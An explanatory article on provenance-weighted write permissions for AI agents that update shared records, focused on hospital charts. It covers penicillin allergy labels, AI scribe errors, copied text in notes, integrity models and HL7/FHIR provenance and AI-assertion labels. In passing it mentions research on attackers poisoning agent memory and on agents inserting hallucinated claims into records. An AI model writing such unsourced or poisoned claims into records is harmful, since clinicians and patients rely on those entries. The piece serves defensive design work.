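# Provenance-weighted write permissions for AI agents that update shared records

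## Shared records, agents that write to them, and permission by source

Provenance-weighted write permissions are rules that allow or forbid an AI agent to change a shared record depending on how the agent obtained the information. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software to search files, fill in forms, send messages and update databases. Provenance is information about where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. For example, the rules may let an agent enter a fact if it read it in a laboratory report but not if it only guessed it, even when it uses the same account. The idea has roots in computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s, and engineers have returned to it now that language models write to systems that other people rely on.

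### Records of truth

A record of truth is a store that many people or programs consult and treat as correct by default, such as a hospital chart or a company's ledger. A doctor checks the allergy list before prescribing without calling the person who entered it. This trust makes the store useful, but it also makes a wrong entry more harmful than a wrong chat reply. A chat reply reaches one reader, who asked the question and knows that a model answered it, while a chart entry reaches readers who never saw how it got there and software that acts on it without a person reading it first.

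Penicillin allergy is a well-documented example. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one hospital patient in ten has a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. Most began with a childhood rash, an upset stomach or a relative's recollection that nobody evaluated. Patients with the label get more second-choice antibiotics, have more of the bowel infections that follow those drugs, and stay in hospital longer. The label is also hard to remove permanently. A correction at one hospital does not reach the records at the next, and *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy “safety alert” with beta-lactam medication history* (Olans, Witt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that 36–49% of inpatients who lose the label have it again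 within a year.

These errors predate AI agents, but agents are a new kind of writer. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, contrast two agents that work on a company's taxes. One reads the accounts and estimates last quarter's revenue; if it is wrong, the accounts are unchanged. The other reconciles the statements, overwrites earlier filings and submits the return, so its mistake has legal consequences before anyone has looked at it. Ang and colleagues add that failures in such systems can spread before anyone detects them. An agent that both reads and writes can also use its own wrong entry from last month as evidence for a new one today.

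### Permission by role and permission by source

Most databases allow or block a write according to who is making it. An administrator gives each account a role, such as nurse or bookkeeper, that carries certain rights. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, physicians, advanced practice providers, nurses and medical assistants fill in most allergy lists. For people, a role implies more than access rights. A nurse has training, is accountable for the entry and usually knows whether the patient merely mentioned an allergy or a specialist tested for it.

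A writer's role was always a loose stand-in for the source of the information. The hospital software in *Penicillin allergy documentation in the UAE* keeps patient-reported and clinician-documented allergies in one module, and studies of other hospitals have found that 30–50% of allergy labels lack the detail a clinician needs to judge the risk. Role is an even looser stand-in with an agent, because one account may write something it heard, something it read and something it made up within a minute, all under the same role. Ang and colleagues point out that databases can control who has access to data, but an agent with legitimate access can still corrupt records or insert hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis).

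Permission by source adds a second test, how the writer learned the information, without replacing the first. A scheduling agent that has no reason to edit the allergy list should not write to it, however good its sources are.

To apply the test a system needs source classes. A source class is the way in which the writer obtained a claim, and four of them cover most cases:

- transcribed speech, which a microphone picked up and software turned into text;
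- a user's statement, which a person typed or entered directly;
- model inference, a conclusion the model drew from other material;
- a verified document, whose issuer the system can authenticate and whose content a competent person has checked.

The first two differ because transcription adds errors of its own, such as dropping the "no" from "no allergy to penicillin". The system uses the source class to set a trust label, a level attached to the stored claim that later rules can read. (Some designs compute a number instead.) A write gate then checks each proposed change and either accepts it, stores it as provisional, asks a person, or refuses it. A provisional entry stays in the store but is marked as not yet fit to act on. The gate has to sit outside the model, because an error that led the model to propose a claim could also lead it to approve the claim.

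### One claim from three sources

Suppose an agent tries to add "allergic to penicillin" to a chart. The claim might come from the patient's statement in a recorded visit, an allergy clinic's report of a positive test, or the agent's own inference from ten years of records in which doctors chose other antibiotics where penicillin is usual. Permission by role treats all three the same because the words and the account are identical. A simple policy by source would distinguish them, and would also detect a claim with no source.

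| How the agent obtained the claim | Source class | Answer of the write gate | Result in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient said it in a recorded visit | Transcribed speech | Store as provisional | An unconfirmed entry with a link to the passage in the transcript |
| The agent inferred it from past prescriptions | Model inference | Ask a person | No entry until a clinician has looked into it |
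| An allergy clinic's report states it | Verified document | Accept | A confirmed entry with a link to the report |
| The agent can point to nothing | None | Refuse | No entry |

Hospitals could mark provisional entries with an existing code. HL7, which develops widely used standards for exchanging health data, has a code for an "unconfirmed" allergy, meaning one that nobody has objectively verified. The same list has codes for allergies that clinicians have confirmed or refuted, and for entries made in error. A draft of the next version of HL7's allergy record also allows a device, not only a person, to be recorded as asserting the allergy.

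Even if nine in ten allergy labels are wrong, there is a reason to keep the patient's remark. Elkhalifa and colleagues stress that the two possible errors are unequal. False labels do slow, invisible damage across a population, while a missed allergy is rare but can cause a reaction within minutes of the dose. A gate that refused everything short of a clinic's report would clean up the list but occasionally remove a warning that a patient needed.

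The gate also cannot sort claims by how serious they look. Novotny, Elmansy and colleagues (2025), in *High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record*, compared the charts of 230 patients at one allergy clinic with the allergists' own assessments. The charts flagged 107 patients as high risk, and the allergists agreed about one of them. Across all 230 patients, agreement on risk was about as low as chance (κ = 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 119 patients who went on to testing, one reacted, and her chart had no high-risk flag. One positive case is too few to estimate how often charts miss a dangerous allergy. The disagreement over the 107 flags is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the severity field is too unreliable for the gate to use.

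The inference from prescriptions is the riskiest of the three because it can be circular. Doctors may have avoided penicillin for ten years because of an old allergy label. If a clinic then disproves the allergy and removes the label, the prescription history remains, and an agent that reasons from it will propose the label again. The clinician who reviews the proposal at the gate can catch this only by seeing the evidence behind the inference, and would probably approve a bare prompt to add a penicillin allergy. A subtler problem is that separately supported facts may not support the relation a writer builds from them, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of what agents write into memory, points out. For example, a chart can show that a patient took penicillin in March and had a rash in March without showing that the penicillin caused the rash.

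Even the "accept" in the table is open to dispute. Elkhalifa and colleagues hold that any language-model summary that could alter an allergy entry needs a link to the source record and a clinician's explicit sign-off, which would change "accept" to "ask a person". They worry about fabrication, but a simple misreading would do as much harm. The clinic's authority covers only what the clinic wrote, but if the model mistakes a negative result for a positive one, the error enters the chart with the highest trust label available. Sign-off takes clinicians' time, though, and a hospital that requires it for every entry loses much of the benefit it wanted from the agent.

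### Two older models of integrity

Two models from the early decades of computer security stand behind these policies. Kenneth Biba set out the first in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. Military computer security had until then dealt mostly with secrecy, that is, with keeping classified information from people without clearance. Biba was concerned with sabotage, where the danger is that unreliable information flows into places that matter. In the model every program acting for a user (a subject, *s*) and every file or other store (an object, *o*) has an integrity level, written *il*. The strict version has two main rules:

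- *s* may read *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*;
- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*.

Therefore, if a program reads one file and writes to another, the second file's integrity level cannot be higher than the first's. The same holds for any chain of programs, so low-integrity data never flows into high-integrity data.

In the allergy example, the strict rules are safe but nearly useless, because an agent at the chart's level may not read the visit transcript and an agent at the transcript's level may not write to the chart. Biba's low-water-mark version lets the agent read anything, but after each reading its level becomes the lower of its own level and that of what it read, min(*il(s)*, *il(o)*). The level does not rise again until someone restarts the agent, so after reading the transcript it cannot enter even the clinic's test result in the chart. Biba found this behaviour "rather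 disagreeable". Recent designs such as *ClawMMU* (2026) avoid the problem by applying the same minimum to each stored claim instead of to the whole agent.

The levels in the MITRE report depend on how much the authorities trust a person and how much damage tampering would do, so in that respect the model is closer to permission by role. But Biba saw that guarding against indirect sabotage requires knowing "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the information, which is its provenance. Any rule about information flows also has a gap. As Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* observe, a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, but it can introduce low-integrity information without reading any. A language model can invent an allergy even when every input is reliable, so the gate needs a rule for claims that it cannot trace to any input.

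David Clark and David Wilson published the second model in 1987 for businesses, where correct books usually matter more than secrecy. The model separates protected data, whose integrity the system must maintain, from all other data, including whatever a person types at a keyboard. Only certified programs may change the protected data, and other procedures check that it is in a valid state, for instance that the books balance. A certified program that takes in unprotected data must either convert each possible value into valid protected data or reject it. Whoever certifies a program may not also run it.

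Biba's strict policy stops low-integrity data from moving to a higher integrity level, while Clark and Wilson allow it through a supervised procedure. The write gate is a procedure of this kind. A step in which a clinician reviews the patient's remark and then confirms or discards it fits their rule closely, but their model has no provisional entry to hold the remark until then. Their approach is harder to apply to medical facts than to accounts, because a program can check whether the books balance but cannot compute whether a patient is allergic. It can establish that a report exists, that it concerns this patient and that it contains the stated result.

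An ordinary chat assistant may lack even that much. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for single-user assistants, rejected Clark and Wilson's model as "overengineered for chat-mediated AI" because it assumes checks that the application itself defines. The framework borrowed only the model's handling of transactions, which it used for an undo buffer.

### Agent memory and shared databases

Many recent experiments study an assistant's notes rather than a hospital database, which affects how far their evidence applies. These notes are the agent's long-term memory, which it writes in one session and reads in later ones. Before the agent reads them, a model often rewrites conversations and documents into short stored facts, a step called consolidation. Researchers can fill such a memory with invented users and corrupt it as they please, but no hospital would let them do that to its charts.

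Memory is a fair substitute in some respects. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three properties that make memory a security problem, and a chart has all of them. A bad entry persists after the conversation that produced it, many slightly biased entries can shift behaviour though none looks wrong alone, and contamination spreads wherever agents share a store. The survey also notes that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. For example, "I think penicillin gave me a rash once" could become "allergic to penicillin" without any attacker being involved.

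An agent's private memory often has one main reader, the agent itself, and a single program can control all access to it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) expressly excludes memory shared between agents. A chart has many readers, some of them at other hospitals, and both people and programs write to it. Much of the memory literature concerns attackers who plant text for an agent to find, whereas most false allergy labels began as honest mistakes, so an attack's success rate is a poor guide to how often an honest remark leads to an error. Memory experiments are therefore good evidence on whether a model keeps track of a source while rewriting, but much weaker evidence on the drawbacks of a write gate on a hospital ward.

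### Storing, showing and acting

"Letting a claim into the record" can mean three separate decisions: whether to store it, whether to show it to someone who consults the record, and whether to act on it, for example by blocking a prescription. People treat these as one decision because in many existing systems the first settles the other two. Olans and colleagues describe allergy alerts that fire on any earlier listing of a penicillin allergy, verified or not, even when the recorded reaction was nausea or the same chart shows that the patient has since taken penicillin without trouble. Whoever enters the allergy is therefore also deciding that later prescriptions will trigger an alert. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that prescribers override more than 90% of medication-allergy alerts and mostly judge that they were right to do so. Overriding so many alerts prepares them poorly for one that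 matters.

When these decisions are made separately, they often have different answers. The patient's remark should be stored and shown with its source, which HL7 lists among the first things a clinician could usefully see, but the remark alone is a weak reason to withhold the best drug. An allergy that a clinic has disproved should also stay visible, so that the next nurse does not add it again, but it should not trigger anything. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, a log showing that the agent consulted the allergy entry before changing a prescription is not evidence that the entry was correct.

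A designer can put the main check at the point of storage or at the point of use, and Louck chose the latter. The agent may store an item from any source, but the source determines whether the item may drive a consequential action, may only inform, or has no authority. This keeps weakly sourced claims that may turn out to be true, and it postpones the judgement until the stakes are known. For example, a remark that is too weak to justify refusing a treatment can still justify asking the patient again.

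But checking claims when they are used protects only the uses that go through the check. With one agent's memory, a single program can check every action that relies on the notes. A patient's chart, however, feeds pharmacy software, exports to other hospitals and printed summaries, and any of these can drop the trust label and present an unconfirmed claim as fact. The more readers a record has outside the designer's control, the stronger the case for blocking doubtful claims before they are stored, and the more a provisional entry depends on keeping its label wherever it is copied.

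## AI scribes and the path from speech to the medical record

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, converts the speech to text and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. According to the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, about 40% of UK general practitioners (GPs) have used one. A spoken sentence passes through the recording, the transcript and the draft before it reaches the signed record. At each stage, the sentence can change, or information about its source can be lost.

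Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately takes it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe still wrote "Thumb spica applied" in its note. The researchers had given this scribe a written transcript and no audio, so mishearing cannot explain the error.

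### From sound to transcript

An audio recording misses visual parts of a consultation, such as a nod or the label on a pill packet that the patient holds up. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. Speech can also be too faint to make out. In one of Fox and colleagues' own consultations, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, but a scribe's note lists a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

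Researchers had measured speech recognition errors before AI scribes came into use. In an older arrangement, the doctor dictated a finished note, software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text and the doctor signed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 such notes from two US health organisations with the original audio. The software in use in 2016 made 7.4 errors per 100 words. It reduced a list of four allergies to "yellow dye" and turned "disagreed" into "did agree". Errors like these read as plausible English, so someone reading only the transcript will probably miss them.

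A consultation is harder to transcribe than dictation because several people talk and none of them is composing a note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a scribe in their clinics, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some had seen drafts that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss someone else's chemotherapy orders, and the scribe included the discussion in the draft. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey, UK GPs reported that errors were most frequent in consultations with several speakers.

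It can be hard to tell afterwards which stage caused an error. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), a scribe in England dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which reversed its meaning. Speech recognition may have missed the word, or the language model may have left it out of the draft. A hospital can find out only if it has kept the audio and the transcript.

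### From transcript to draft

The drafting model selects what seems to matter, shortens it and sorts it under headings such as history, examination and plan. This step loses much of the information about source, which in conversation comes from who is speaking, how firmly they speak and what they say next. In the splint case, the transcript contained both the proposal and the retraction, but the model kept only the proposal. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications. The scribe did not invent the splint, since the clinician had mentioned it, and it did not simply reverse a negation. Two of the three scribes made the error, but only in this one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

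Other changes of status were more widespread. Scribes recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinician had not yet arranged it, and listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for some telephone consultations, based on what the patient had described. A temperature that a patient had taken at home was listed among the measured vital signs as an impossible 13.7 °C. Apart from that number, most of the material in these notes came from the conversation, but the scribes had recorded proposals as completed actions and patients' reports as clinicians' observations.

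Scribes can change the certainty of a statement in the same way. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that the software wrote "possibly this" as if it were definitive. Another found that it recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. In one draft, the software recorded the clinician's own diagnosis as something the patient had said. Clinicians also reported that a draft might keep an early version of the patient's story unless somebody explicitly restated the later one. This resembles the splint error and suggests that scribes handle corrections badly in ordinary clinics too.

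Models also fill gaps. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Better instructions may help. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested different ways of having GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations. A revised prompt, which among other changes let the model write "unknown", reduced the number of major hallucinations from four to one. But when the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, there were 25 major hallucinations. Although these are single comparisons on an old model, they are a reason to doubt that a list of extracted facts is a safer basis for a note than the conversation itself.

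### How often drafts contain errors

The main studies report very different error rates, partly because they counted different things. Fox and colleagues used recorded UK consultations with actors as patients, simulated US visits, and scenarios they wrote. AI models searched the resulting notes for possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and could benefit from alarming results, but they used none of its commercial products and released their prompts and findings.

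*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. The 31 physicians, who had volunteered to try a scribe, used it to produce 7,545 drafts from real visits and rated 356 of them, all from their own visits. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. Asgari and all the co-authors worked for Tortus AI, which develops a scribe.

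| Study | Material | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes by three commercial scribes | AI models told to reject any doubtful error | 31.3% of notes had at least one error |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | The physician who had seen the patient | 18% of notes had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes written from transcripts | Two doctors, with a senior clinician to decide | 1.47% of note sentences were hallucinated; notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences |

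Most of the roughly twentyfold gap between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from the unit, because 1.47% is a share of sentences. The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or about two for every five notes. The omission rate is also low because it is a share of all sentences spoken, but it still amounts to nearly four omitted sentences per note. Most of the omissions were minor, whereas the doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% is also an average across 18 experiments of very uneven quality, so it does not describe any single product. The experiment that extracted facts first accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

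The definition of an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same suspected errors in 115 of their notes under two instructions. The model found errors in 27.8% of the notes when told to reject an error if there was any defence for what the scribe had written, and in 96.5% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. Neither figure is the true rate, but two clinicians who checked samples seemed closer to the second standard, since they judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they were shown, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever was flagged.

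The results also depend on who judges the notes. The physicians in the Davis pilot worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and half of them took less than 40 seconds to enter a rating. They knew things that no transcript contains, but they could not report that a note left out something they had also forgotten. They found omissions in 18% of notes, which is close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found when they counted omissions by note, but the methods differ so much that the agreement could be luck.

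For a write gate, the subject of the errors matters more than the overall rate. The scribes in *One note in three* had no access to patient records, and a connected system would have supplied many of the names and dates they fabricated. Without name and date errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The largest remaining group concerns allergies and medication, with 111 of the 618 confirmed findings, or about 47 distinct errors once duplicates are merged.

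The evidence is mixed on whether AI scribes write worse notes than clinicians. Asgari and colleagues found that clinicians' notes from the same kind of transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes, but fewer omissions. In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration and summarised by NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, some with accents, background noise or masks. Fox and colleagues report that the AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. However, 55% of the scribe users in the GP survey rated the output better than their standard notes.

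### What clinicians change and miss before signing

The usual answer to these error rates is that a clinician reads every note before it enters the record. Fox and colleagues explain that, in Great Britain, this review is the reason a scribe that summarises consultations does not count as a medical device.

The dictation study is often used as evidence for human review because it measured errors before and after. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on scribes, credits human review with reducing the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The detailed figures from Zhou and colleagues show that transcriptionists made most of the corrections, reducing the number of significant errors from 468 to 41. Doctors then reduced it to 21. With an AI scribe there is usually no transcriptionist, so the clinician reviews the raw draft alone. If clinicians still caught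 only about half of the errors they saw, far more would remain in the signed notes. One error that survived both checks in 2016 was the loss of "PRN", meaning "as needed", from a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, so the signed note had the patient taking it every four hours regardless of pain.

Clinicians edit AI drafts, sometimes heavily. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the software had written them. An untouched note could be a good draft or one that nobody read, and the signed record doesn't show which.

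Most edits concern clinical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of the 713 edits they coded, 40% concerned tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in several categories. Only 4% changed how certain a statement was, although many of the clinicians interviewed at the same institution said they routinely restored lost hedges. The researchers may have coded some of these repairs as changes to a diagnosis, and clinicians may also have let many overconfident sentences pass. The sample is not enough to tell, because it contains only edited notes and no recordings to check them against.

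There is little direct evidence of what clinicians miss. *One note in three* did not include a signing step, but it cites a scribe company's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the difference may be false alarms by the automated reviewer. The clinicians were also taking part in a study, which is unlike signing off notes at the end of a clinic.

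Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people sent to Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. Several patients had noticed errors that professionals should have caught but missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but was told it was a typo. The 44 people chose to respond, so their accounts can't show how often errors occur, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

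Checking a draft thoroughly takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would come to 90 minutes for 20 patients. It adds that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Participants in a UK regulator's workshop, cited by Fox and colleagues, warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. People who approve AI agents' actions can tire of checking in the same way.

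### Transcribed speech as a source class

Strictly, only a scribe's transcript deserves the label "transcribed speech", though a simple policy would apply it to everything the scribe writes. The draft note is a model's rewriting of speech, and the splint example shows that the rewriting can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. An inheritance rule, which gives a derived claim the lowest trust label among its inputs, would not help, because the only input was accurate. The rule would also have to lower the label for the rewriting step. One way is to reserve "transcribed speech" for passages quoted from the transcript and label the draft's sentences as model inference until someone has compared them with what was said. Comparing a whole note would be slow, so a hospital might require it only for allergies, medications and orders, where a false entry is most likely to lead to action.

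The class is too broad even for quoted passages. "There's no swelling" is an observation when a clinician says it during an examination and a report when a patient says it over the telephone. A useful label would identify the speaker and distinguish what someone reported, observed, proposed, ordered or withdrew. Software would have to infer some of this from the conversation and could get it wrong, but some of it is available elsewhere. The appointment system records which consultations took place by telephone, so a write gate could refuse physical examination findings from those consultations without relying on the scribe.

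The gate could also require a supporting passage for every claim. That would stop the aspirin allergy, since nothing audible supports it, and the patient named Gemzar. It would not stop the splint if the gate checked only that the words "thumb spica" occur in the transcript. The check, whether done by a person or a program, must also cover the sentences that follow those words.

A clinician's signature on a note is weak grounds for raising the trust label of the claims in it. The signature covers the whole note, including sentences the clinician may have skimmed, and later readers cannot tell which sentences were skimmed. The evidence on editing supports raising the label only for claims the clinician has confirmed one by one. For allergies, HL7's codes for confirmed and unconfirmed entries could record this confirmation, but a claim can lose its code when text is copied from note to note.

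None of these rules can catch omissions, because a gate can check only what someone proposes to write. One of the allergy errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed was a note that recorded a prescription but left out the allergy status the patient had just given. Catching this requires a separate comparison that starts from the transcript and looks for what the note lacks. Language models are poor at this so far. In the group's companion study, models that reviewed notes scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with something missing.

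## Copied text and source fields in electronic health records

An error in a signed note can spread when clinicians copy the text into later notes or when software reads the entry and acts on it. Electronic health records already have fields for recording where a claim came from. These could limit both kinds of spread, but only if people fill them in and programs check them.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

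*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease. The diagnosis came from a summary in his medical record marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool that helps GP practices process incoming documents.

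The summary dated from about the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, likely from angina, and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. The document supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City. These details look like they came from a sample document, but Annie's maker, Anima Health, did not answer Nolan's questions, and how they got into the man's record is still unclear.

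An NHS representative told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis therefore entered the record even though human review had found the error. It came to light the day after the man opened the letter, when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at his routine blood test.

Nolan saw the records and the NHS acknowledged the error, so the false entry is well established. Its link to the screening invitation is inferred but likely. If the link is real, the AI label helped the patient and the nurse work out what had happened but did not stop the letter. A write gate that checked whether the issuing hospital exists could have blocked this entry without medical judgement.

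### How text spreads from note to note

Hospital clinicians write a new progress note on each patient every day, rarely from scratch. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, analysed 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians and medical students at the University of California, San Francisco, where the software had begun to log the origin of every character. The writers had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%. The software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record, such as the medication list. Imported text can be more reliable than typed text, since a laboratory value imported directly from the laboratory system has no typing errors.

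For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) studied all 104 million notes that staff at the Penn Medicine health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicated. The method misses paraphrases and counts shared templates as copies. In four common types of note, the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. A change of record software at Penn's hospitals during those years may explain part of the rise.

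Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copied errors can multiply until nobody can correct them all, but they did not count errors. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, counted them in an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Across 60,127 notes from 2017 to 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the typed or dictated share fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes by residents with laboratory results, drug charts and other primary data, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. One note still reported that a patient's oxygen reading had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. By then the reading had fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

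Copying may not have caused all of these errors. The reviewer looked only at copied text, so its error rate can't be compared with that of typed text. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan, which a clinician could also make while typing. Copying is a more convincing cause of the 11% that were outdated statements. Notes with more copied text had somewhat more of these (ρ = 0.22, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

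Copying can also give a claim the wrong source. At Penn, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author's note. In 10% of the notes that Grattan and colleagues reviewed, the entire physical examination came from another author, although a reader would assume it was the signer's own observation. A patient's single remark, copied into five notes, can also look like five pieces of evidence. Promotion raises a claim's trust label after a person confirms the claim or independent sources agree on it. A rule that simply counted agreeing notes would promote a claim because people had copied it.

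Steinkamp and colleagues argue against banning copying. Clinicians copy lasting facts forward because few colleagues have time to search the whole record, and a ban would leave those facts scattered across old notes. The US health system Geisinger instead lets staff copy free text only if they note its original author, date and time, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*. AI scribes may make such rules more important. *For the record* cites several studies in which notes grew longer after scribes were introduced, while clinicians typed a smaller share of them.

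### Source information in notes and in FHIR

The traditional clinical note, known as a SOAP note, already sorts claims by source. Its four headings are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment (what the clinician concludes) and plan. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) credits the medical note with keeping observation, inference and verified fact apart. The headings work well for someone reading the whole note but are less useful to software, because a sentence loses its heading when someone pastes it elsewhere, and a scribe can put a patient's report under "objective", as some did with telephone consultations.

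FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, has more precise fields. It divides a record into entries called resources, each holding one item, such as an allergy or a prescription. Release 5 is the current published version, and HL7 members are voting on drafts of release 6.

One type of resource, called Provenance, describes how another resource came about. According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, its main fields are:

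- the target, the entry that somebody created or changed, usually in a specific version;
- the agent, a person, organisation or device responsible for the change;
- the entity, any material that went into it, such as a transcript or a report;
- the activity, and when it happened.

Each Provenance resource covers one activity, so an allergy entry that began as speech would need one resource for the transcription and another for the step where a model extracted the allergy. Software could follow these from the entry back to the transcript and the recording.

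In FHIR, the application that makes a change also prepares the Provenance resource for it. The receiving system usually creates a separate log entry, AuditEvent, but this mainly records who did what and when. The receiving system can check that a cited report exists, but it cannot tell from Provenance alone whether the agent used it. If the application lets the model choose which source to cite, the field is a form of self-labelling, in which a model assigns the source class of its own claim.

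FHIR also has a verification status for diagnoses and allergies. Both can be "unconfirmed", "confirmed" or "refuted". A diagnosis can also be "provisional" (a tentative conclusion) or "differential" (one of several competing explanations). For allergies, release 5 added "presumed", which HL7 defines as a high likelihood based on the available clinical information. These values indicate how certain a claim is but little about its source, since a patient's remark and a model's guess can both be "unconfirmed".

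The "unconfirmed" label also doesn't restrict a provisional entry enough. Under HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, when several substances might have caused a reaction, systems should record each as unconfirmed so that software can still check for it. A hospital that does not want such entries to block prescriptions would have to add that rule itself. HL7's instructions for refuted allergies are closer to what a write gate needs. Systems must display refuted allergies, much as Wikidata, a public database, keeps discredited claims under its lowest rank. Anyone adding an allergy should review the refuted ones first, which could stop an agent from restoring a disproved penicillin allergy.

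### Marking data that AI has produced

HL7 also has short labels for who or what asserted a piece of data, including PATAST for a patient, CLINAST for a clinician, DICTAST for dictation software and AIAST for artificial intelligence. The labels go in the metadata that every resource has, so a program can read them without knowing whether the entry is an allergy or a blood test. Of the existing fields, these are the closest to source classes.

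HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide, requires the AIAST label on every resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI changed only one element. A further label can mark the element itself. The guide explains how to use Provenance to record the AI system, its prompt, the data it received and any human reviewer, but leaves this optional. An earlier draft let developers choose between the label and Provenance. In Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes from an August meeting of developers, John Moehrke of HL7's security group says that without a compulsory label, programs would have to keep searching for Provenance to find out whether AI was involved.

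The AIAST label does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. HL7 relies on the system that produces the data to declare AI's involvement honestly and completely, and its guide does not cover how to detect undeclared AI use. An entry without the label may therefore still be the work of an AI.

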